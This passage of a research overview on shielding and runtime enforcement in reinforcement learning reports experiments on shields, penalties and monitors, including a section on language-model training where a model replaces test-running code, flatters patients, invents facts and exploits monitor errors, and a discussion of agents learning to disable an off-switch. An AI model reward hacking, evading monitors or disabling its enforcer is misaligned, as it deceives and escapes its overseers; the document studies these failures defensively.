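Guaranteeing that an agent never violates a rule is sometimes impossible or impractical. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps at or below a limit ε. The horizon h is finite because even a tiny risk at each step makes a violation nearly certain over a long enough run.

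*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests this with a drone that delivers a package past some buildings while the wind sometimes pushes it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route. Shields with limits of 3% and 5% over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls. A shield with a limit of 0 made it fly all the way round the buildings, and it earned a lower reward.

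However, a limit on the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose no bracket is available, a parcel at the edge has a 2% chance of falling at each step, and ε is 5%. The shield permits the second placement because the robot could finish on the next step, with a risk of 2%. It also permits waiting first, since waiting once and then finishing has a total risk of 3.96%. If the parcel is still there after one wait, the same calculation applies, so the shield permits another. After 35 such steps the parcel is more likely than not to have fallen, although the shield permitted every action.

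The overview discusses three interpretations of "safe enough", using an agent that makes four choices between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk. The overall risk must not exceed 10%, so the agent can take the risky action once. A shield could:

- allow the risky action whenever the agent could behave safely afterwards, which permits it all four times, for a total risk of 34%;
- allow it only if the agent hasn't already used it, which counts past risks even when nothing went wrong;
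- never allow it, which is possible here but in other environments could leave the agent with no permitted action.

The overview adopts the first interpretation, as its definition of a probabilistic shield shows, and acknowledges that the resulting policy may exceed the limit.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. In an environment like the one in the proof, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but an agent that would take it in both is not. When an agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, the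 shield can't determine what the agent would have done in the right room, so blocking the action would interfere with the acceptable policy that takes it only in the left room. The same problem arises in the right room. To leave both acceptable policies alone, the shield would have to allow the fatal action in both rooms, and then an agent that takes it in both would certainly die.

A shield can keep the guarantee by favouring some acceptable policies over others, for example by allowing the fatal action only in the left room. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. To build towards one, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add choices the agent has made as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The offline version takes these choices from existing logs, while the online version starts without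 data and updates the shield after each run.

Updating the shield during a run would be unsafe. In the coin-toss example, the shield would approve the fatal action in whichever room the agent had entered. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but together they would allow both fatal actions.

Heck and colleagues compared their shields with the classical kind and with the δ-shield, which blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest alternative in the same state. These are two of their results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%:

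| Shield | Power management: risk | Choices allowed | Drone delivery: risk | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Online | 6.2% | 87.0% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Offline | 9.7% | 90.8% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Offline, without memory of the run | 15.5% | 92.4% | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The δ-shield never intervened in these two cases, so the risk stayed above the limit. It did well on a larger drone map, where it allowed 91.5% of choices at a risk of 13.9%, while the offline shield allowed 74.3%. A designer couldn't have known this without calculating the total risk. Memory of the run was important for the drone but not for power management.

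The new shields need more computation. In the drone task in the table, the classical shield handled 2,700 decisions per second and the online shield about 700, which is still fast enough for many robots. All these methods assume that the designer knows the exact probabilities.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A designer would have to estimate the chance of a fall from trials. Suppose a parcel at the edge falls in 2 of 100 test steps. The best estimate is 2%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. With a limit of 5%, a shield that uses the 2% estimate permits the second placement without a bracket, although the true risk might be above the limit. If the parcel falls in 20 of 1,000 steps, the interval narrows to 1.2%–3.1%, and the designer can be much more confident that the risk is below the limit.

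Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields directly from such intervals. Their method assumes that the environment always picks the worst probabilities within the intervals, and it gives the agent a violation budget. If the acceptable risk is p, the run starts with a budget of p. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget v(s′) to every state s′ that might come next. Each v(s′) must be at least the lowest risk the agent can guarantee from s′ onwards. The shield accepts the choice only if

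worst-case average of v(s′) ≤ current budget.

They proved that every policy the shield accepts is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. They also proved that if the shield calculates the lowest achievable risks exactly, it can accept every safe policy. (When the shield uses a simplified model, this second result needs further conditions.)

This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because here the agent gives the shield more information. Before the coin toss, the agent has to divide its budget of 0.5 between the rooms. It could assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, for an average of 0.5. The shield would then allow the fatal action only on the left. An agent that prefers the right room can do the reverse. The drawback is that the agent has to learn how to assign budgets as well as how to act.

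Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and set the overall confidence at 95%. The robust shields met the required level of safety in these tests. Shields based on point estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes, although they often earned high rewards. The robust shields were overcautious when data was scarce, and in the slippery version of Pacman the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The proof is stronger evidence of safety than the tests, which could easily miss a small excess of risk because they used only 15 runs for each configuration, averaged over three random seeds.

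The proof relies on the samples covering everything that can happen, but no number of samples can establish that an outcome is impossible. A bracketed parcel that survives 10,000 steps might still fall on the next one. The designer therefore has to know in advance which outcomes are possible, or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, so that enough samples would probably reveal it.

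### When the robot cannot see the whole state

Suppose the robot's camera can't see behind the shelf, where a colleague may have fitted the bracket earlier. The robot could be in either of two states, with the bracket fitted or not, and placing the second parcel is safe in only one of them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) handles this by tracking the set of states the agent could be in. After each action and observation, the software keeps only the states still possible. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, it can remain safe from every state in the new set. It therefore blocks the second placement until the robot has fitted a bracket itself or received evidence that one is there.

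For rules that must hold with certainty, the software only needs a model of which moves between states are possible, not how likely each state is. If the rule only covers what to avoid, the model may also contain moves that never occur in reality. If the robot must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the moves that are possible, because an imaginary move might be its only route to the goal.

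### When the rules change during a run

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a rule about where the robot must not go. Preparing a shield in advance for every combination of rules would take an exponential number of computations. Recomputing the shield after each discovery could take too long.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, divide the work. Before the run, their software computes one shield for each possible basic rule. During the run, it combines the shields for the rules currently in force and allows only the actions that all of them allow. This may leave some states with no action, for example if one shield permits only turning left and another only turning right. The software therefore deletes those states and repeats the backward computation from there.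 (Schneider's enforcers avoid this difficulty because stopping the program satisfies all of them.)

The robot could also be in a state outside the new shield's winning region. To prevent this, the software treats everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe, which keeps the robot within the area it can see. The software also switches to a new shield only when the robot's current state is safe under that shield.

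In Corsi and colleagues' navigation experiments, the robot never violated its rules. Preparation took a few minutes, and each shield update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Recomputing the shield from scratch took up to five times as long. A delay of several seconds would be too long for a car in traffic but may be acceptable for a robot that can stop safely.

Other online shields examine only the states that the agent can reach within a fixed number of steps, so their guarantee ends at that horizon. The one-step checker on the edge slot shows the risk of a horizon that is too short.

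### Making sure the task gets done

A shield for the parcel rule still lets the robot wait forever. The simplest solution is to add a deadline, which turns the liveness property "eventually finish" into a safety property. Suppose the robot must finish with both parcels on the shelf within ten steps. The designer adds a step counter to the model and runs the same backward computation. The honest run with the bracket takes four steps, so the robot can waste six. After that, the shield blocks waiting and allows only actions that bring the task closer to completion.

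The deadline also lets the designer find the problem with the missing bracket before the robot moves. If the robot can't fit a bracket, every plan either misses the deadline or breaks the rule about shelved parcels. The computation then deletes the starting state, which shows that the task is impossible.

For a goal without a deadline, a shield can at least keep the goal reachable. On the parcel shelf, it would block the agent from finishing early with one parcel. Carr and colleagues proved that the agent then reaches the goal with probability 1 if it is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action infinitely often. An agent that always keeps some probability of choosing each allowed action is fair. The proof gives no limit on how long reaching the goal takes, and a trained policy that always waits in some state isn't fair.

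Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, designed a shield that pushes the agent towards the goal. It covers all ω-regular properties, which are the rules that a finite automaton can check on endless runs. They include everything a designer can write in LTL. The shield takes an already trained policy that assigns a probability to each action and adjusts these probabilities during the run. A precomputed template sorts actions into three kinds:

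- The shield sets the probability of an unsafe action to zero.
- If the agent may take an action only a limited number of times, its weight falls each time the agent takes it.
- If the agent has to keep taking some action from a group, the weights of those actions rise with every missed opportunity.

After n missed opportunities, the new weight of a required action is its original probability plus g × n, where g sets how strongly the shield pushes. The shield then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and drops any action whose share is at or below a threshold θ. (Anand and colleagues write γ for g, but it has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

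Suppose both parcels are on the shelf with the bracket in place, and at each step a badly trained robot has a 99.9% chance of waiting and a 0.1% chance of finishing. Without the shield, it would take 1,000 steps on average to finish. With the shield, at g = 0.1 and θ = 0.1, its chance of finishing on the next step rises to about 50% after ten waits. After 90 waits, the probability of waiting is below 10%, so the shield removes that option and the robot has to finish.

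The shield can exceed the limits on enforcers described earlier because it can choose the robot's action and, in its model, the goal is always reachable. If no bracket were available, the shield couldn't make the robot finish the task either.

Anand and colleagues proved that the shielded agent satisfies the rule if it starts in the winning region. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a small enough g keeps its expected reward as close as desired to the original policy's. This second result means less when rewards are discounted, because a push that weak can delay the required behaviour until later rewards hardly count.

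They tested the shield on 383 randomly generated grids, with 100,000 steps on each. A robot had learned to collect reward in one region and now also had to keep visiting another. The regions were far apart in 189 grids and close together in 194. For comparison, they made the original policy more random, so the robot would sometimes wander into the required region. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the required region much more often than this more random one. Increasing g led to more visits and less reward, especially when the regions were far apart. They didn't compare their method with the closest existing shields, because the software for those was unavailable.

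### Repairing the rules during a run

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, address a different threat to progress, an environment that stops behaving as the designer assumed. Their specifications state the assumptions explicitly, in the form "if the environment does this, the agent guarantees that". They use GR(1), a restricted part of LTL for such specifications. Computing a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, whereas the time for full LTL can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

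When the environment violates an assumption, the software pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. It then checks whether the agent can still keep all its guarantees. If not, the software weakens the guarantees too, and computes a new shield. The shield keeps the agent's goals achievable but doesn't force the agent to pursue them.

One test involves a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The designer assumes that these two conditions never occur together. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under this assumption and then tested them in an environment that violated it. The repair software changed the rule so that the pump has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. These are the averages over ten training runs:

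| Agent | Success in training | Success in the changed mine | Reward in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Fixed shield with both original rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also succeeded every time, but its reward was −1,018 because it follows a set strategy and doesn't learn to earn reward. The agent with the adaptive shield gave up very little reward to follow the rules.

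The second test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. In the test environment, oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The fixed shield based on the original oxygen model failed every time. The adaptive shield succeeded every time, with an average reward of 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct model from the start. That difference may be due to chance, because each shield had five training runs and the results varied widely between runs. Two methods that train agents to keep a cost below a limit also kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, but their rewards were only about 20.

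"Success" here means keeping the repaired rules, which may require less than the original ones. In the mine, the pump no longer has to run during a flood if there is methane. That exception is sensible, but other repairs might remove something the designer considers essential. In the parcel task, a fall from a bracketed slot could lead the software to weaken the rule that shelved parcels stay shelved. If the robot still earned a reward for every placement, it would then have a reason to cause such falls. The software writes out each change in readable form, so a person can review it before the robot resumes work.

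## Training an agent with the enforcer in place

An agent that trains with an enforcer collects different experience from one that trains without it, so it usually ends up with a different policy. Before training, the designer has to decide when to switch the enforcer on and what reward the agent gets for proposing a forbidden action. The designer also has to decide whether the learning algorithm credits the result to the proposed action or the executed one, and whether the agent can see the monitor's state. These choices affect how well the agent learns its task and how it behaves if someone later turns the enforcer off.

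### Enforcing from the first step or only afterwards

The simplest plan is to train the agent normally and add the enforcer at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent trained this way may never learn to act safely by itself. If the enforcer is active during training, exploration is safer, but the agent may come to rely on it. The textbook's third option is to keep the enforcer on and give the agent a signal, such as a penalty, so it learns to propose safe actions directly.

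Adding the enforcer only after training can ruin a policy that earned a high return without it. With the original reward table and a discount factor of 0.95, a parcel robot trained without a shield learns to keep placing and removing parcels. If the designer then adds a shield that replaces every removal with "wait", the robot places both parcels and waits forever, for a return of 1.95. A robot trained behind the same shield learns that trying to remove a parcel gains nothing and that finishing earns 5, so it places both parcels and finishes, for a return of 6.46.

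Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this effect on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Their enforcer was a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as it can. The drone's permitted area was 5% smaller than the path it had to follow, so the filter had to intervene. A drone trained without the filter earned a return of 222 out of a possible 250 when flown without the filter and 200 with it on. Drones trained with the filter on and a moderate penalty for each correction earned 214.

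That gain is smaller than it looks, because a drone trained without the filter but with a well-chosen penalty for violations earned 210 under the filter. Safety during training is a much stronger reason to switch the filter on early. Without the filter or a penalty, the drone broke a limit on 83% of training steps, compared with 0.2% for drones trained with the filter. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers softened the limits slightly so that the filter could always find a solution. The filtered drones also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, partly because every practice flight began in a safe state, but each step took about five times as long to compute.

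An agent trained without a shield can do its task well and still behave unsafely. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with and without a shield in small grid worlds, using five runs per setting. In a world with slippery ground and lava, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. In another, where an adversary could catch the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low.

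*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested whether a carefully designed reward could replace the enforcer during training. The agents had to choose each control command and how long to wait before the next one. Agents trained with the reward alone needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode as those trained with the enforcer.

### What a blocked action earns

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to reward an agent when the shield replaces its proposed action. The agent can receive either a punishment for the proposal or the reward that the replacement earned.

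The second option can teach the robot that a forbidden action is a good one. Suppose both parcels are on the shelf and the shield replaces "remove" with "finish". Proposing "remove" then earns 5, the same as proposing "finish", so the robot has no reason to prefer either. It may learn to propose "remove" and still complete every run correctly while the shield is on, but it will start taking parcels down if someone turns the shield off.

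A small penalty for each blocked proposal breaks the tie. With a penalty of 0.1, proposing a removal is worth 4.9, and the robot learns to finish. In principle, the penalty never lowers the best return the agent can earn with the shield in place, because any policy that proposes a forbidden action could propose the replacement instead and get the same result without the penalty.

In practice, penalties can still lead a learner to a worse policy. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. The shielded agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. With penalties, or with only one proposed action, it settled on longer paths. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drones also received less reward when the penalty was very large, perhaps because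 random exploration near a limit was punished too heavily.

### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

If the robot proposes "remove" and the shield executes "wait", the learning algorithm has to record one of them as the cause of what followed. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows why this matters. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each step it moves the estimate towards

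r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

If the algorithm updates its estimates only for executed actions, its estimate for "remove" never changes, because the shield blocks every removal. This does no harm if all estimates start at 0, since the estimate for finishing soon rises above 0. But designers sometimes start with high estimates to encourage exploration. If all estimates start at 10, "remove" stays at 10 and the robot keeps proposing it. Each time, the shield makes the robot wait, so the robot finishes only when it acts at random. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by updating the estimates for both the proposed and the executed action after an override.

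Sources disagree about whether to credit the action the agent proposed or the one that was executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training value estimates on the executed action, because otherwise the algorithm attributes outcomes to actions that never happened. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from actions chosen by their current policy, must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can use either, because they can learn from actions chosen by any policy.

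Both recommendations make sense because they apply to different environments. If the estimates are meant to describe the world without a shield, crediting "remove" with the result of waiting is a mistake. If the shield counts as part of the environment, proposing "remove" leads to waiting, so crediting it with that result is correct.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, found that recording the agent's proposed action, with a penalty when the enforcer overrode it, worked best overall. Crediting the executed action helped when the enforcer chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it substituted a different one. The survey suggests that the agent's policy would rarely have chosen a very different substitute. It recommends crediting executed actions only in off-policy learning.

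An agent that also learns a model of its environment can record both the action it proposed and the action that was executed. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the proposed action to train the policy and the executed action to train the model. It also penalizes corrections by subtracting the distance between the two actions from the reward.

Whether training records the agent's chosen action or the executed one can affect whether the agent learns to interfere with its enforcer. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) adds a function P(a | π, s) to the usual Markov decision process, giving the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises the consequences for Q-learning and for SARSA, a similar algorithm that updates its estimates with the next action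 taken instead of the best one. Q-learning ignores possible overrides of the next action, and so does SARSA if it uses the agent's own choices. An agent trained with SARSA on executed actions takes later overrides into account and tries to disable the off-switch.

If the parcel robot could reach a switch that turns off the shield, the original rewards would give it a strong reason to press it. With a discount factor of 0.95, pressing the switch when the shelf is full and then cycling forever is worth 0.95 × 9.74 ≈ 9.26, compared with 5 for finishing. With one-time bonuses, the robot gains nothing by pressing the switch, but the switch should still be out of reach.

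### Whether the agent sees the monitor's state

When each removal needs a new approval, a removal command works only if the monitor has an unused approval on record. To a robot that can't see this record, the same command on the same shelf seems to succeed or fail at random, just as one-time bonuses seem random when the robot can't see the flags.

Alshiekh and colleagues therefore give the agent the shield's state as an extra input. Algorithms guaranteed to find the best policy still find it, as they do with a reward machine, provided that the shield chooses replacement actions the same way throughout training. A designer who changes the replacements partway through, or repairs the rules as in the mine-pump example, loses the guarantee for the earlier training.

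The agent doesn't need the extra input for simple rules. If the robot may never remove a parcel, for example, the positions of the parcels already determine what the shield will block.

Carr and colleagues tested whether this kind of information helps when the agent cannot see the whole state. They gave some agents the set of possible states that their software tracks for the shield. In one maze with hidden traps, a shielded agent without this input took roughly 2,000 episodes to learn what its observations meant, while a shielded agent with it learned quickly. But agents that had the input and no shield still took unsafe actions, even after training.

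### WiseML: five rules and 150 grids

WiseML, the 2019 monitoring framework of Mallozzi and colleagues, was an early direct test of enforcing invariants while an agent learns. It sits between the agent and the environment and processes each step as follows:

1. A perception component turns raw observations into labels, such as "there is water ahead".
2. A meta-monitor activates the monitors whose context applies. For example, it switches on the door rule when the agent detects a door.
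3. The active monitors check the agent's proposed action.
4. If the action would break a rule, the monitor adjusts the reward. In enforcing mode it also blocks the action, and either substitutes one that the designer chose or asks the agent for another.

A monitor can also run in shaping mode, where it changes only the reward. Neither the agent nor the environment needs any modification.

The test environments were square grids with two rooms, a door, a light switch and a goal in the far corner. Water covered a quarter of the free cells, and stepping into it ended the episode. When the light was off, the agent's sensors did not work. Mallozzi and colleagues enforced five invariants:

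| Pattern | Rule | Enforced action |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Never step into water | None specified |
| Universality | The light is always on | None specified |
| Precedence | The light must be on before the agent enters a room | None specified |
| Response | If the agent detects a light switch and the light is off, it turns the light on | Toggle |
| Response | If the agent detects a closed door, it opens the door | Toggle |

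The experiment used 30 random grids in each of five sizes, 150 in total. Each grid had ten training runs with WiseML and ten without, for 3,000 runs overall. The agent received 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for dying and −0.005 per step. With WiseML it also lost 0.1 for each attempted violation, equal to the penalty for 20 steps. A run counted as converged when the agent consistently reached the goal and its behaviour and value estimates had settled.

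| Grid size | Converged with WiseML | Converged without | Average catastrophes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 3,053 |

With WiseML, the agent never stepped into water. The design guarantees this if the labels are correct, as they all were in the simulation. The catastrophe counts cover only runs that converged, so they leave out most of the unprotected runs on the larger grids.

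When both agents converged on the same grid, the WiseML agent took 39% to 55% fewer steps on average. The 55% figure is for the 15 × 15 grids, where only six of the 300 unprotected runs (2%) converged, so it is based on very little data.

To reach the goal, the agent had to turn on the light and open the door, and two of the monitors forced it to do each one whenever it was in the right position. Blocking alone therefore cannot explain the faster learning. Mallozzi and colleagues describe the invariants as unrelated to the task, but they also call turning on the light an implicit sub-goal. The WiseML agent had safe exploration, forced helpful actions and extra penalties all at once, and no version of the experiment separated their effects.

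None of the rules concerned a reward loop. Reaching the goal earned the 10 points and ended the episode, so the agent had nothing to gain from undoing work. The results show that runtime rules can protect a learner from hazards and help it through a task, but the experiments did not test whether such rules prevent reward hacking. Mallozzi and colleagues also used WiseML only during training, so they did not find out how the agents behaved without it.

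Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, use an enforcer to speed up learning. Their shield blocks unsafe actions and also any action that can't lead to the best return. With the original parcel rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, the best return comes from cycling forever, so the shield would have to block "finish". The method avoids such cases by assuming that every unsafe action receives the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. A reward with a profitable loop breaks this assumption, so the designer would have to repair the reward first.

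### Experiments with shielded learners

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings:

- **Grid worlds:** A robot visited coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls, staying too long on a bomb or colliding with an opponent. The shielded robots never broke a rule and tended to learn faster.
- **Driving:** A simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.
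- **Seaquest:** A submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but not too early without any rescued divers. The shield prevented violations and made no difference to the game score.
- **Water tank:** Shielded and unshielded learners both found the best way to run the valve, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

These shields only blocked or replaced unsafe actions, so they are better evidence than WiseML that enforcement itself can speed up learning. However, part of the speed-up in the grid worlds came from the extra information the shielded learner got whenever the shield overrode an action. After each override, the algorithm updated its estimates for at least two actions, and for up to four when the robot ranked three actions.

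Carr and colleagues found a simpler reason why shields help, which is that they let the agent see the reward for success early in training. In their maze of traps, an unshielded agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. The benefit was much smaller in a task where the shield rarely had to block anything.

### What happens when the shield comes off

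Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the video game Snake. Their shield calculated the risk of a collision during play and blocked moves whose risk exceeded a set limit. Every shielded agent earned more reward during training than the unshielded one.

To see what the agents had learned, the researchers then tested them without the shield. Some had trained with an "informed" shield, which also gave the agent −100 for every move it blocked. These are the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, with 1,000 test games in each condition:

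| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% risk limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% risk limit | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield on, but the agent that had never had a shield was clearly the best without it. The penalties helped, but the agents that received them still did worse than that agent. Könighofer and colleagues suggest the agents found the penalties hard to interpret. An unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, while the informed shield penalises a move that might lead to a crash several moves later. They conclude that a shield used in training should stay on afterwards.

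*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) trained 880 agents in 88 configurations and found that they sometimes became dependent on their enforcer. Penalties, including penalties for interventions, were the most effective way to train agents that behaved safely. The study also found that a well-designed reward generally mattered more than safe exploration.

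Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drones show how much the size of the penalty can matter. These are the average returns in tests with and without the safety filter:

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
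| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The drone that scored highest with the filter was almost useless without it. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 reduced the return by less than 2% and made the drone fly about as well without the filter as with it. Every drone still broke the limits when the filter was off, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

Carr and colleagues tried removing the shield gradually. After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, they began applying it with a probability that fell from 1 towards 0, so the agent sometimes experienced the results of unsafe actions. Averaged over six tasks, these agents committed 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards. When the researchers turned the shield off all at once, the figures were 1,867 and 502, and for agents that never had a shield they were 3,153 and 1,023.

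Fading out the shield is a good option if a few violations are acceptable and the reward already discourages them. In four of the six tasks, the forbidden outcome carried a negative reward of between 10 and 1,000 points. The original parcel reward does the opposite. If the shield blocks each removal with probability p, always trying to cycle from a full shelf is worth

(1 − p)γ / (1 − pγ − (1 − p)γ²).

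At a discount factor of 0.95, this exceeds the reward of 5 for finishing once p falls below about 0.65. From then on, training with the fading shield would teach the robot the exploit that the shield was meant to prevent, so the designer has to repair the reward before removing the shield.

### Monitors in the training of language models

Researchers have also used monitors to discourage reward hacking when training language models by reinforcement learning. These monitors usually read a finished answer, so they can't prevent it as a shield would, but they can change what the model learns from it. Trainers can subtract a penalty from a flagged answer's reward, or they can discard the answer, which is often called screening.

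Penalizing flagged runs and discarding them have different effects on the parcel robot. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of cycling runs and no honest runs. At a discount factor of 0.95, cycling earns 10.74 and honest work earns 6.46. A penalty makes cycling earn less than honest work on average if 0.9 times the penalty is greater than the difference of 4.28, so the penalty has to exceed about 4.76. If the trainers discard flagged runs instead, the robot doesn't learn from most of the cycling runs. But in the cycling runs that the monitor misses, cycling still earns more than honest work, and no penalty setting can correct that.

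Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied these choices with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They built three training environments:

| Task | What the reward favours | How the model can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Solve programming problems | Passing the tests | Replace the function that runs the tests |
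| Answer patients' medical questions | Agreeing with a physician, with half the reward for agreeing with a mistaken patient | Tell patients what they want to hear |
| Write short biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality | Add many invented facts |

The researchers used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge is a larger language model that reads the answer. They trained the model ten times in each condition.

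On the programming task, every run without a monitor ended in reward hacking. Subtracting a penalty when a monitor flagged an answer did not prevent this in most runs. The models also learned less programming than a model trained without the loophole. Some models learned to exploit errors in the monitors, and stronger penalties increased this risk.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate at the start.

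With a simulated monitor of 90% accuracy, an honest attempt earns more on average than a successful hack once the model solves more than 20% of the problems, which was its success rate before training. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, or 0.5 after the penalty, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 if the model solves 35% of the problems and the monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of its attempts. With the same rate of wrong penalties, that average falls to 0.8 when the model solves 20%.

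This may help explain why easier problems reduced reward hacking. When Wong and colleagues used a dataset on which the model began with a 49% success rate, only 60% of runs without a monitor ended in hacking. Doubling the length of those runs made little difference.

The evidence on penalties and screening is mixed. Earlier experiments, posted in December 2025, used the same model and programming loophole, with three runs per condition. A perfectly accurate monitor almost eliminated reward hacking with either method. With imperfect monitors, penalties worked better. Hacking exceeded 20% of answers in four screening runs but in only one penalty run. In one screening run, the monitor discarded more than half of the answers, so the few hacks it missed strongly influenced what the model learned. But at equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2 percentage points more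 problems.

In 2026, Wong and colleagues instead recommended screening when the monitor is a probe, because penalties push the model to change the internal activity that the probe reads. Some screened runs still ended in reward hacking, and screening did not help when the monitor was a judge. Differences between the probes may explain much of the disagreement. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of hacking on similar programming problems, and the standard 2026 probe on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from their own unmonitored runs, it also suppressed the hacking.

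Choosing the size of the penalty was again a trade-off. Light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop the hacking. With the heaviest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's score, training collapsed in 40% of runs and the model gave only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They made the monitors flag more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening. On the medical task, both monitors reduced the rate of reward hacking by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. On the biographies, the improved judge reduced the rate of reward hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30%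 of those that appeared as the model learned. All these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers already knew about, so a monitor for an unknown loophole might do considerably worse.

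## Applying such rules to language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for software to do something, such as edit a file, run a program or send a payment. A gate is an enforcer that receives each call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another.

The parcel robot has a handful of commands, so its designer can list every action and its effects. Tool calls are harder to handle because each one carries data, such as a file name or an amount of money, with no limit on the possible values. Some calls, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Nobody has a complete model of what will happen when an agent runs a program it has just written, so a designer usually can't compute a shield by working backwards from every violation. No sensor can supply a label such as "this file is finished", so another language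 model may have to judge that, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### A coding agent with two rules

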